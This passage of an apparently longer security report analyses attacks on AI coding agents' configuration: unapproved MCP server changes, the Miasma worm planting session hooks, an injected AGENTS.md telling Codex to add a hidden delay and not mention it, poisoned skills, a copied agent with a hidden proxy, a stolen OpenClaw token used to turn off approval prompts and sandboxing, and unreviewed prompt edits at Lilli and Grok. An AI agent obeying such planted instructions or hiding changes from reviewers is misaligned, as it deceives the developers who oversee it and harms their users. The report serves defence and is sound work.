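Suppose a developer trusted the company's repository in January, when its settings were harmless. In July, an intruder with a colleague's stolen password changes the command behind an MCP server but keeps the server's name. When the developer downloads the latest code and starts the agent, the new command runs without an approval prompt. Mindgard reported this behaviour in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI in February 2026. Anthropic closed the report as "Informative", OpenAI as "Informational / P5" and Google as "Won't Fix – Intended Behavior".

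Mindgard's best argument is that developers are asked to trust a workspace at one moment, with one set of files, and the prompt doesn't mention future commits or people who haven't joined the project yet. Anthropic replied that trusting a workspace includes trusting its contents as they change, and that teams should catch bad changes through code review. Mindgard doubts that a reviewer will notice one changed word in a forty-file proposal, especially if the reviewer doesn't know that the word starts a program.

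In 2025, Cursor tied its approval of an MCP server to the server's name rather than its command. When Check Point reported the problem, Cursor accepted it as a flaw (CVE-2025-54136) and, according to Mindgard, released a fix in thirteen days. According to Microsoft's documentation, its code editor, VS Code, requires a new confirmation when a server's configuration changes.

OpenAI answered that repeated prompts cause approval fatigue, in which people learn to click yes without reading. Mindgard replied that these settings rarely change, so prompts would be rare too. Neither side offers measurements, though Mindgard's expectation is plausible for a project that no longer changes much.

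A better argument for the vendors than fatigue is that a repository is full of code developers run anyway, so an intruder who can change a settings file can usually change a test or a build script as well. Datadog Security Labs found some evidence for this when it looked for ways to run code without declaring a hook. In Claude Code, it used an environment value in the project's settings to make the software start a program from the repository instead of the real Git, the tool that tracks changes to code. Datadog concludes that any list of dangerous values will be incomplete. Checking only MCP entries would have missed this change, but checking a digest of the whole settings file would have caught it.

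Mindgard still has the stronger case on later changes. A command in the settings runs at startup without approval or a sandbox, whereas a test runs when somebody asks for it, and the agent may need approval or have to run it in a sandbox. Checking the settings for changes would block the one route of attack that only requires the developer to start work, though it would not make a hostile repository safe.

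By August 2026, OpenAI's Codex required a fresh review of changed hooks, though Mindgard had wanted this for all settings that can run code. Datadog found that a project's MCP servers still started as soon as the user trusted the folder. There seems to be little reason to review changed hooks but not changed servers, since both start a program and the fatigue argument applies equally to both. Google's documentation also describes a check on changed hooks, but Mindgard's complaint about Gemini CLI concerned changed MCP entries.

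Adversa AI also objected that even the first approval is poorly informed. In its tests, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor's command-line agent and GitHub's Copilot CLI all started a project's MCP servers once the user accepted the trust prompt, which had "yes" selected by default. Gemini CLI listed the servers by name and Cursor gave a general warning about them, but the other two didn't mention them. Claude Code used to warn about MCP servers and let users trust the folder without them, but Adversa AI says version 2.1 removed both the warning and the option. Anthropic therefore seems to have withdrawn some of the clearer wording it added in response to the 2025 reports.

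Anthropic declined this report as well, consistent with its position that code breaks a security boundary if it runs before the user says yes, but not if it runs afterwards. Anthropic now documents a separate approval prompt for the servers in a project's configuration. Adversa AI had found that a project's own settings could approve those servers silently, so the value of the prompt depends on whether a project can still do that.

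Requiring a user's consent is a weaker defence when no user is present. Anthropic states that Claude Code's trust check is switched off in non-interactive runs, which are common on build servers. Adversa AI showed that a stranger's proposed change could therefore start a program on a build server with no human involved. The company also showed that an approval prompt can misdescribe the action being approved.

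Datadog advises developers to treat accepting the trust prompt for an unfamiliar project as permission to run the project's setup script. A developer who wouldn't run that script on a machine holding company credentials should open the project in a disposable environment.

### Is launching a configured command a flaw?

In April 2026 a dispute began over the part of MCP that starts local servers. Anthropic maintains official MCP libraries, which other developers build into their products. These libraries run the commands that applications pass to them. If the program a command starts is not an MCP server, the library returns an error, but the program has already run. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls this a critical flaw at the core of the protocol.

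Many products let users type in details of an MCP server, and some pass that text straight to the library. OX Security, a software security company, ran its own commands on six live platforms this way. It made more than 30 separate disclosures and argues, reasonably, that one change to the libraries could have protected every product at once. OX's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes two options that the company put to Anthropic. Developers could set a fixed list of commands for users to choose from, or they could be required to switch on an explicitly labelled "dangerous mode" before running anything else.

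Anthropic called the behaviour expected. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post, quotes Anthropic's reply that "this design does represent a secure default". The best argument for that view is that a local server is a program, so something has to start it. The library receives only a command, so only the application can check whether it came from the developer's own file or from a stranger's web form. LangChain and FastMCP, two projects that build on the same design, gave similar answers.

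Smimite, whose team audited its own MCP server after the announcement, considers the finding narrower than its headline because it concerns applications that let untrusted people supply the command. OX's figure of 150 million downloads counts copies of software, not exposed systems. OX estimated that 200,000 servers are vulnerable but found about 7,000 on the public internet. It also announced ten CVEs, but its table lists the same CVE number for two of the ten products.

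One of OX's own examples shows a weakness in its proposal. Flowise, a tool for building agents, already limited users to a list of approved programs. OX bypassed the limit in one step because an approved program could start another. A list of program names in Anthropic's libraries could be bypassed in the same way. A list of complete commands, with every argument fixed, would be harder to bypass, but a developer would have to approve each new server before users could add it.

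The feature is therefore meant to launch a configured command, and the flaw arises when a product lets an outsider write that command. The CVEs reflect this by naming products such as LiteLLM and DocsGPT rather than the protocol. Anthropic is right that the bug belongs to those products, but that is a weak reason to reject the "dangerous mode" label. The label would have required one extra line from honest developers, and it might have made some of the teams whose products OX found vulnerable stop and think.

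OX listed three of the ten products as patched. Windsurf, an AI code editor, was not one of them, and its flaw, CVE-2026-30615, needs a different remedy from the others. Windsurf's agent could edit its own MCP configuration. Hostile text from a website led the agent to add a server, which started immediately without approval. OX describes the attack as needing no user interaction, although the victim first has to visit the site and copy a prompt from it. Checking what users type would not have helped, because the agent wrote the entry itself. An agent that reads untrusted text should not be able to change the settings that control its own software.

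## How does tampered configuration reach agents that are about to be launched?

Developers rarely write all of a new agent's configuration themselves. To set up a second agent, the furniture shop's team might copy a repository, install packages, add a skill for booking deliveries and borrow a popular prompt from a public library. Each step brings in files that somebody else wrote, and the agent loads some of them before its first task. An intruder who controls one of those files can tamper with the agent's configuration without access to the shop's systems.

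### A shared repository: the Miasma worm

In June 2026 the Miasma worm spread through shared repositories. It steals credentials from a developer's machine, writes to every repository those credentials unlock, and waits for other developers to open them. Tenable's *What the Miasma campaign reveals about the new supply chain threat model* traces Miasma to an earlier worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, whose code the hacking group TeamPCP published on 12 May, allowing anyone to run a similar campaign.

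A week later, on 19 May, an attacker uploaded three malicious versions of durabletask, Microsoft's library for long-running jobs, to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. Kurmi (2026), in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, reports that the attacker bypassed the project's build process by using a stolen publishing token. Anyone who checked the source code on GitHub would have found nothing wrong. Microsoft had the packages withdrawn within two hours of the first upload, but by then the malicious code could have collected cloud keys and passwords from any machine that ran it.

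Miasma appeared on 1 June in 32 of Red Hat's packages on npm. According to Tenable, the stolen session cookie used in that attack had been on underground markets for seven weeks. On 3 June, the worm poisoned 57 more npm packages and began writing directly to source repositories. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) reports that it changed five repositories belonging to one maintainer in 49 seconds.

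On 5 June, an attacker used the contributor account involved in the May attack to add a commit to Azure/durabletask, the library's GitHub repository. The commit message described a code change, but the commit left the existing code unchanged and added five files: a program that steals credentials and four configuration files that each start the program through a different tool. The attacker dated the commit March 2020 so that it would appear among older commits, and marked it to skip the project's automatic tests.

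| Tool | What the commit added | What starts the program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A session-start hook | The software, when a session begins |
| Gemini CLI | A session-start hook | The software, when a session begins |
| Cursor | An instruction file presenting the program as required setup | The model, if it obeys |
| VS Code | An automatic task | The editor, when someone opens the folder |

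Only the Cursor file needed a model to follow its instructions. Kurmi describes the hooks as running automatically. Claude Code's trust prompt would have protected few durabletask developers, because most had probably accepted it long before the commit arrived.

Kurmi offers three possible explanations for the account's second appearance. Microsoft or the contributor may not have replaced every credential after May, the worm may have infected the contributor again, or the attacker may have used someone else's token and forged the contributor's name. SafeDep states that the attacker used the contributor's own stolen token, which would rule out the third explanation.

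Hours after the commit, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in 105 seconds. Kurmi infers from the speed that an automated system disabled them. One of the repositories held a component that customers' build pipelines download whenever they deploy to Azure Functions, a Microsoft hosting service, so deployments failed around the world. If the furniture shop had used that component, it could not have launched a new agent that afternoon, even though its own files were clean.

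### Disabled repositories and infected ones

The evidence for planted files covers far fewer than the 73 disabled repositories. SafeDep searched GitHub for repositories that contained both the Claude Code hook and the Gemini CLI hook, and found 123 across dozens of accounts. It named two that belong to Microsoft, Azure/durabletask and Azure-Samples/llm-fine-tuning, and both are among the 73. Many news reports nevertheless treat all 73 as infected. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026) reports that the worm compromised all of them, and TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* gives the same impression.

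SafeDep's count is a minimum, because GitHub's code search covers only a repository's default branch, the version that visitors see first. Some of the other 71 repositories may have carried planted files on other branches. But GitHub could also have disabled them as a precaution, perhaps because the stolen account had access to them. Microsoft told Expert Insights that it had "temporarily removed some repositories" while it investigated potential malicious content, and had restored them all after review. Microsoft also notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded something from these repositories.

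Part of the confusion came from timing. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft*, which first listed the 73 repositories, called their connection to Miasma circumstantial until somebody could look inside them. A few days later, ComplexDiscovery's *When the worm targets the assistant* warned that nobody had shown that the Microsoft repositories carried the files aimed at AI tools. Kurmi's and SafeDep's examinations of the commit show that durabletask did carry them, but don't show whether the other repositories on the list did.

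SafeDep's own figures can also mislead, because they include the number 123 for two different counts. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm*, a follow-up scan on 11 June, found that 86 of the original 123 repositories still carried the malicious program. A new search found 37 more, which by coincidence brought the number of live infections back to 123. Both of Microsoft's repositories were clean by then.

### Why removing a bad package can leave its hooks behind

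When a developer uninstalls a package, the package manager deletes the files it installed, but it keeps no record of files that the package's code wrote elsewhere while running. A malicious package can therefore add a hook to the project's settings file within seconds, and the hook remains after the package is uninstalled. The three npm packages that Datadog found planting hooks in Claude Code projects worked this way. Where Miasma wrote directly to a repository, there was no malicious package to remove. SafeDep notes that the published packages of the maintainer whose five repositories it examined were clean, so a scan of the shop's list of packages would have found nothing.

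Replacing stolen credentials doesn't remove the hook either. Dataminr, a company that tracks security threats, found that source code published by Miasma's operators targets 15 AI coding agents. Dataminr warns that the planted files may remain after a team replaces its tokens and steal the new ones at the next session. The team therefore has to remove the files first, or create the new credentials on a different machine.

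The worm also hid copies on branches that maintainers were unlikely to check. The team behind MeterSphere, a software-testing platform, removed the planted files from the default branch of one repository on 8 June. Three days later, SafeDep found the program on three other branches. A developer who starts an agent from one of those branches loads the hook that the team believed it had deleted. Checking commits for a suspicious author would not have helped, because all but three of the 808 malicious commits that SafeDep catalogued carried the real maintainer's name and email address. SafeDep recommends searching every branch for the malicious program itself.

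The maintainer whose five repositories the worm changed in 49 seconds had already replaced his tokens and rebuilt both of his laptops from scratch in May. GitHub's logs later showed that the worm had used a token created in January. GitHub can issue many tokens under one authorisation for an application. Cancelling one token leaves the others working, and only cancelling the authorisation disables them all.

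Six days after SafeDep published its list of 123 repositories, their owners had cleaned 21, and GitHub or the owners had disabled, deleted or hidden another 16. Almost all the cleaned ones belonged to organisations with security staff or to maintainers who had publicly dealt with the attack. The rest belonged mainly to individuals, students and small teams, whose projects other developers may still copy. The campaign also continued. ThaiCERT's *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code* (2026) reports that on 24 June an attacker used a stolen maintainer account to update more than 20 npm package versions in under three seconds.

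### A dependency that rewrites the instruction file

A package can also change what an agent reads without stealing any credentials. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, demonstrated this against Codex. *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (Vaughan, 2026) dates the publication of this demonstration to 20 April 2026.

In NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, a developer asks Codex to change a program that uses a malicious library. When Codex builds the program, the library's code runs. The code checks whether it is running inside Codex's environment and, if so, writes its own AGENTS.md file. The new instructions are to add a five-minute delay to the program, whatever the developer asked for, and not to mention it. Codex follows them and proposes the altered code for review. Comments hidden in the code also discourage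 the model that summarises proposed changes from describing the delay.

The library looks for Codex first, so a developer who tests it on an ordinary machine sees nothing unusual. Vaughan points out that the file stays in the repository, so it also affects later Codex sessions there. For the shop, the first session might be a routine update to the refund tool, and the harm might come a week later in a session that never uses the malicious library.

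OpenAI replied that the risk is not significantly greater than that of an ordinary compromised dependency, according to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for developers. That is a fair point about access, since a malicious library could add the delay itself without involving Codex.

But going through the agent gives the attacker two further advantages. First, a reviewer is more likely to accept the harmful line than an unexplained edit, because it arrives in a change that Codex wrote at the developer's request, with a summary that explains everything else in the change. Second, the attack can get out of an isolated environment. If Codex works in a temporary machine with no network access, the library can't send anything out and loses its access when the machine closes. But the code that Codex proposes is meant to leave the machine, and it may reach production.

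NVIDIA's demonstration used a harmless delay and is not evidence that criminals have attacked Codex this way. The attack works because the build can write to the files that instruct the agent. A team can prevent this particular attack by making the instruction file read-only before the build starts, or by discarding any changes to it afterwards.

### Skills that carry hostile examples

A skill reaches the model more directly than a package does, because its main file, usually called SKILL.md, contains instructions for the agent. Anyone can publish a skill. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a public marketplace that has more than 631,000 skills and does not require security review.

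In April 2026, Qu and colleagues published experiments they call PoisonedSkills. Because current models often refuse plainly harmful instructions, the researchers hid the harmful step in the code examples and configuration templates that a skill provides for agents to copy. Suppose the shop's delivery skill includes a sample script for booking a van, and one line, labeled as a routine check, sends the company's settings to an outside server. An agent booking a van adapts the sample, keeps that line and runs the result, even though the skill's written instructions never tell it to send anything.

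The researchers used a language model to generate 1,070 hostile skills from 81 hand-made starting points, covering 15 categories of attack from MITRE's catalogue. They tested the skills on eight combinations of four agents (Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex and Gemini CLI) and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Between 11.6% and 33.5% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the combination. When the researchers gave the harmful step as an explicit instruction instead, none succeeded against the best-defended combination.

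Even at the low end of that range, 11.6%, a batch of 1,070 skills would include about 124 that work, and an attacker could publish only those. Automated scanning of the skills' contents caught 90.7% of the attacks, but 2.5% got past both the scan and the model's own safeguards.

As with poisoned rules files, the results depended on the combination of model and software. Removing the software's safeguards made one model carry out harmful steps 11.3 times as often but had little effect on another. Vendors confirmed four security issues and released two fixes.

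The main limit of PoisonedSkills is that every test began with the hostile skill already loaded. In a real attack, somebody first has to publish the skill, a developer or agent has to choose it over thousands of others, and the agent has to load it for the task. Qu and colleagues left those steps to later work, so their rates measure how dangerous a hostile skill is once an agent is using it, but not how likely an agent is to end up loading one.

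### Honest skills with exploitable flaws

A skill written in good faith can also let an attacker in. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) examined accidental flaws in all 48,682 skills listed in March 2026 on ClawHub, the largest public registry. In its scenario, the attacker can't change the skill and controls only something the agent reads, such as an email. The attack therefore begins as prompt injection, but if it gets code to run on the machine, that code can then tamper with the agent's configuration.

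The researchers first looked for outdated packages. Of the 3,128 skills whose package versions they could determine, 49.6% relied on a version with a publicly known flaw. In 78.3% of those skills, at least one flaw was already public when the author published the skill. Attackers could not reach most of the flaws, however, because many skills never used the package they listed or used a part of it that the flaw didn't affect. Input from the agent could reach the flawed code in only 3.0% of the affected skills.

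Flaws in the skills' own code were rarer than flaws in outside packages but much easier to exploit. Li and colleagues reviewed 848 suspicious skills by hand and confirmed that 315 would run text from the agent as a command or as code. In an isolated test environment, they exploited 21 of 22 flaws in skills' own code and none of 14 flaws in outside packages. A registry that ranks its warnings by the number of outdated packages would therefore direct attention to the wrong skills.

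They then ran 200 of the suspicious skills with a live agent and put hostile text in the content it was handling. For the shop, that text could be a "delivery address" in a customer's email. The attacker's code ran in 97 cases (48.5%). In 95 of those, the agent had copied the hostile text into a command, and the shell, the program that interprets commands, ran it before the skill started, so the skill wasn't to blame. The hostile text reached a flaw in the skill itself in only 10 cases (5.0%).

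Of the 97 original attacks, 92 worked again when rerun with the shell, and 10 worked when the researchers replaced the shell with a tool that passes each value to the skill as plain data. This change didn't require modifying any skills. The model was a less dependable filter. In a pilot test, it tended to rewrite a suspicious city name but passed along web addresses and dates unchanged, and an explicit instruction in the hostile text overrode its caution.

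The live tests used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so the 48.5% is a poor guide to current agents. That figure also applies only to skills that a scanner had already flagged. The division between the shell and the skill should apply better to current agents, because it depends mostly on the software. The count of 315 involves some judgement, since two reviewers who labelled the same cases agreed only moderately about which flaws an attacker could use. The study covers one registry in full, but no others.

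Setup instructions can also make a harmless skill harmful after someone has reviewed it. Li and colleagues estimate that 910 skills contain risky setup instructions in SKILL.md, such as telling the agent to download a script from the internet and run it immediately. Only about 40 have similar instructions in their installation programs, so checking only the installers would miss nearly all of them. Whoever controls the script's web address can change the script at any time before the agent downloads it, so the shop could review every file in the skill without seeing the code that will run.

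Authors seldom fix these weaknesses. Six months later, 55% of the skills with vulnerable packages had a new version, but their authors had dealt with only 1.7% of the known flaws. Copying also spreads the problem, because correcting the original skill doesn't correct its copies. The researchers found 2,538 groups of nearly identical skills, and about a fifth of these groups included copies by different authors.

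### A copied agent with a hidden proxy

People also copy whole agents. LangSmith, LangChain's platform for building and testing agents, includes a public library called Prompt Hub where users share prompts and agents. A shared entry can contain model settings as well as text. Noma Security found that these settings could specify a proxy server between the agent and its model, and named the flaw AgentSmith.

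An attacker could publish a useful-looking agent whose settings pointed to the attacker's proxy. A visitor who tried the agent with their own API key sent the key, the conversation and any uploaded files through that proxy. The proxy could forward everything to the real model and return its answers, so the agent would seem to work normally. Reading the prompt carefully was no protection, because the prompt itself could be harmless.

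The danger was greater for someone who copied the agent into their own organisation, because the proxy setting came with it. If the shop had adapted such an agent for customer support, every customer's conversation would have passed through the attacker's server from the first day. Its staff would have had no reason to suspect the setting, because they hadn't entered it themselves.

Noma reported the flaw in late October 2024, and LangChain released a fix about a week later. LangSmith now warns users who try to copy an agent with a custom proxy and shows a notice on the agent's page. Noma published its account in June 2025 and rated the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10.

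LangChain replied that the problem was limited to public sharing in Prompt Hub and did not affect its core platform or private deployments. It said it had found no evidence of exploitation and that only people who chose to use a malicious prompt were at risk. This describes the faulty component accurately but understates who could be harmed. The attacker would have read messages from the shop's customers, who would never have visited Prompt Hub or chosen a prompt. A warning shown during copying also doesn't protect copies made earlier, so anyone who took an agent from the library before the fix should check its model address and replace the key it used.

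A related flaw, CVE-2026-45134, affected programs that use LangSmith's code library to download prompts from the hub and load them directly, rather than people who copy prompts. The library treated a stranger's public prompt much like one from the developer's own organisation, although a prompt could contain model settings and other stored objects that affect how the program behaves. LangChain now requires developers to state explicitly that they want to load a public prompt from another account. OX Security had asked Anthropic for a similar label on the commands that start MCP servers.

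The explicit choice makes developers notice that they are trusting a stranger, but it doesn't make the stranger's prompt safe. The prompt can also change later. If the shop's agents fetch it at every launch without naming a fixed version, its owner, or somebody who steals the owner's account, can publish a new version at any time, and the shop's next agent will start with it.

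## What can an intruder do through an agent's management console?

An intruder who can sign in to an agent's management console can change the agent directly, without planting a file or waiting for a developer to copy one. Staff use the console to change agents every day, so the intruder's edit takes effect the same way a legitimate one does.

### What a console controls

Products differ, but a console usually controls prompts, tools, permissions, credentials, logs and releases. For the furniture shop's customer-support agent, read and write access would give an intruder these powers:

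| Setting | Read access shows | Write access allows |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The refund limit and other instructions | Raising the limit or changing what customers hear |
| Tools | Which systems the agent can reach | Adding a tool or pointing one at another server |
| Permissions | Which actions wait for a person | Letting refunds through without approval |
| Credentials | Any keys that the console displays | Replacing keys with ones that have wider access |
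| Logs | Conversations and tool results | Stopping the recording or deleting records |
| Release | Which version customers are using | Giving every customer an altered version |

An intruder with read access can copy what the console already holds. One with write access can also affect later sessions, and can often read data too, for example by changing the model address to collect future customers' messages. They can also turn off the agent's restrictions from the console instead of looking for a way around them.

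Read access can still do more lasting harm than write access, because the shop can restore an old prompt in a minute but can't get customers' messages back once somebody has copied them. A key that an intruder reads in one console may also give write access to another system.

### OpenClaw: a stolen console token

OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own computer or a rented server. They talk to it through apps such as WhatsApp. A program called the gateway links the model, the tools and the chat apps, and the user manages the gateway through a control panel in a web browser. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) concludes that an intruder who compromises the gateway can reach every component it connects.

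The flaw CVE-2026-25253 came from a convenience feature in the control panel. OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, explains that the panel accepted the gateway's address from the link that opened it, immediately connected to that address, and sent the user's stored token, a secret string that proves the user has signed in. An attacker could make a link that named their own server as the gateway, and anyone who followed it gave away the token.

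Most users run OpenClaw on a machine that accepts no connections from the internet, but a thief could still use the token by going through the user's browser. depthfirst, the security company that found the flaw, describes the attack in *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026). The browser runs on the same machine as the gateway, and the gateway didn't check which website a connection came from, so a hostile web page could connect to the gateway through the browser.

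The stolen token carried administrator rights, including the right to change the approval rules. depthfirst used it to turn off the prompts that appear before dangerous commands, and then to make commands run directly on the computer instead of in an isolated container. The console's programming interface offered both changes as ordinary settings, so neither required a flaw in the sandbox. depthfirst could then run any command on the machine. The attack finished within milliseconds of the user opening the page.

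OpenClaw's approval prompts and sandbox are meant to limit what the agent does if the model makes a mistake or follows an injected instruction. They do not protect against someone who holds the operator's rights. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) similarly traces the risk to the close connection between signing in to the gateway and controlling what runs.

OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, which asks the user to confirm a new gateway address. OSV gives the flaw a severity of 8.8 out of 10. OSV's *GHSA-93rg-2xm5-2p9v* (2026) gives 6.9 to a later flaw that let people read some of the same console's startup settings without a token. The two scores come from different versions of the scale, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much worse write access is.

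The fix blocks one way of stealing the token but doesn't reduce what a thief can do with it. GitLab's *GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp* describes another leak, in which OpenClaw's Mac app put a reusable administrator token in the link that opened the panel. The panel saved the token in the browser, where scripts could read it. OpenClaw fixed this leak in March 2026. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) stated that OpenClaw still treats anyone who has signed in to the gateway as a trusted operator. An intruder with only the token could not have switched off the sandbox if the gateway had required a fresh administrator sign-in first.

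On 4 February, the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) reported no confirmed widespread exploitation. It advised users to replace their tokens and check their logs for unauthorised configuration changes. The log check matters because neither updating the software nor replacing the token undoes altered settings.

### How many OpenClaw installations were exposed?

Several organisations scanned the internet for OpenClaw control panels in early 2026, and their totals differ more than twentyfold. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* gives the lowest figure in the table below. The next lowest is from Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a report for the security firm Bitsight. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports the first count by SecurityScorecard, a firm that rates companies' security. CyberDesserts' *What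 Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives two later figures, and *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, gives the highest.

| Reported by | Date in 2026 | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Pages with the control panel's title |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Different installations added up across daily scans of the default port |
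| Infosecurity Magazine | February | 40,214 | Installations at 28,663 internet addresses |
| CyberDesserts, citing SecurityScorecard | February | 135,000 | The peak of the same firm's continuing scans |
| CyberDesserts, using Censys data | 31 March | 63,070 | Installations that answered a scan that day |
| *ASTELD* | Late March | Over 500,000 | Installations reported as facing the internet |

Cruz's total includes installations that were online for only one day, so it is higher than the number online at any one time. SecurityScorecard's first total counts installations rather than addresses, and one address can host several.

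CyberDesserts compares the 135,000 with the 63,070 and concludes that exposure fell by about 53% in six weeks as owners updated their software and closed public access. The two figures come from different firms' scans. Censys's own figures nearly tripled between January and March, although it identified installations differently each time. Whether exposure rose or fell therefore depends on which earlier figure is used. The figure in *ASTELD* is about eight times Censys's count from roughly the same week, and a gap that large is more likely to come from different counting methods than from new installations.

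An intruder can't necessarily control an exposed installation, since most of the panels Censys reached still required a token. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 63% of the installations SecurityScorecard found were vulnerable, but SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4%. The lower figure may cover only flaws that let an attacker run code, since the firm counted 12,812 installations with such flaws, about 32% of its first total.

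An easily guessed token is also weak protection. OpenClaw accepted the letter "a" as a password when Cruz tested it, and versions released before its final name change could run without a password. By default, the gateway accepts connections only from its own machine, but users who wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere often changed that setting or put a relay in front of the gateway. A relay can make strangers' connections look local, which may let them skip the sign-in step.

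These totals are useful mainly as a measure of how many people had put an agent's console on the public internet, where anyone could try to sign in. They don't measure exposure to CVE-2026-25253, because they leave out installations on private machines, which the flaw also affected, and include public ones whose owners had already updated. Weak access control is also the most common type of problem in OpenClaw. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) sorted reported OpenClaw weaknesses by type and found that 35.3% concerned access, compared with 11.7% that concerned running untrusted code.

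### McKinsey's Lilli: writable prompts behind a web flaw

An intruder can also change a console's settings without opening the console, by writing to the database that stores them. In February 2026 CodeWall, a startup that sells automated security testing, directed its AI agent at Lilli, an internal AI platform at the consulting firm McKinsey. McKinsey built Lilli for its more than 43,000 employees, who use it to search the firm's research and analyse documents. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that within two hours the agent could read and write the whole production database. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that the model use cost $20.

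Lilli had more than 200 endpoints, the addresses where other programs send it requests, and 22 of them didn't require a login. One of the 22 saved employees' searches to the database. It handled the search text safely but copied the names of the data fields directly into a database command. This flaw, called SQL injection, lets an outsider's text become part of the command. Developers have known about it for decades.

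Lilli's system prompts were in the same database. CodeWall writes that an attacker could have rewritten them with a single request, without releasing new code. The attacker could have skewed the advice consultants received, or removed the instructions that stopped Lilli from revealing confidential material.

The often-quoted figure of 95 prompts comes from CodeWall's report of "95 configs across 12 model types", which covers both prompts and model settings. CodeWall lists these configs among its finds beyond the database, and states separately that the prompts were in the database. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) and a security director quoted by The Stack both describe the configs as 95 writable system prompts, which goes a little further than CodeWall's report.

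CodeWall's account supports different conclusions about what its agent could reach, what it read and what it changed:

- **Reachable:** 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts and the system prompts.
- **Read:** at least some live records, including an employee identifier and individual employees' search histories.
- **Changed:** nothing that CodeWall reports. It describes its testing as "verification-only" and writes only of what an attacker could have done to the prompts.

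In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up*, the security commentator Kiledjian objects that CodeWall blurs the difference between reaching data and taking it. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, so its totals could be records that the agent retrieved or just the number of rows in each table. Kiledjian still finds the flaw credible, partly because McKinsey confirmed and fixed it. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, also told The Stack that McKinsey's staff had read and amended the post before publication.

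McKinsey told The Stack that it had fixed the flaw within hours. Its investigation, with help from an outside forensics firm, "identified no evidence" that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data or confidential client information. This fits CodeWall's account if the agent read only employee records. But McKinsey's statement doesn't mention the prompts, so it doesn't rule out that somebody else had changed one earlier. Wharton sensibly recommends that after every such incident, companies ask whether anyone altered the model's behaviour, as well as what data leaked.

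Rajat Rai, the security director whom The Stack quotes, called the causes "classic AppSec failures", meaning ordinary mistakes in securing an application. Kiledjian agrees that this was a conventional web flaw with unusual consequences. They seem right, since a login requirement or proper handling of field names would have stopped the attack, and neither is specific to AI. The consequences were unusual because the prompts were stored where the search feature could write to them. If that feature had been able to write only to its own table, the same flaw could not have changed how Lilli answered 43,000 people.

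### xAI's Grok: a change that bypassed review

The Lilli case shows what an intruder could have changed, but somebody did change the prompt of Grok while the public was using it. xAI's statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, dates the change to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The edit directed the Grok bot that replies to posts on the social network X to give a specific answer on a political topic.

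Users noticed because Grok's answers had nothing to do with their questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that people who asked how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, or how much a baseball player had earned, received replies about South Africa. CNBC got similar answers when it tried. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the behaviour stopped within a few hours and that someone deleted many of the replies. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day and published its explanation late on Thursday.

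xAI said that whoever made the change had circumvented its review process for prompts. It didn't name the person, and heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that it didn't explain how that person had such extensive access. Its promise to stop employees from editing the prompt without review strongly suggests an insider. Grok itself told users that a "rogue employee" was responsible, but that is poor evidence, because a chatbot has no way of knowing who edited its prompt.

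A similar incident had occurred three months earlier, in February 2025, when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Engadget reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval. By May xAI had a review process for such changes, but someone could still release a prompt to the public without going through it.

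A prompt change can also weaken a model's protections. xAI's safety framework (2025) lists system prompts among its safeguards, since they instruct Grok to refuse clearly criminal requests. An intruder who can edit the prompt can delete those instructions, though the model's training and separate filters would still stop some requests.

### Did xAI keep its promises?

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Outsiders can check only the first properly.

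xAI began publishing straight away, but the published prompts soon proved incomplete. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies, and an official explanation blamed a passage in the system prompt. The software developer and blogger Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that this passage had never appeared in the published versions. xAI did publish two other prompt corrections that month, which Willison (2026) describes on a page of posts about the company.

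The record after that is mixed:

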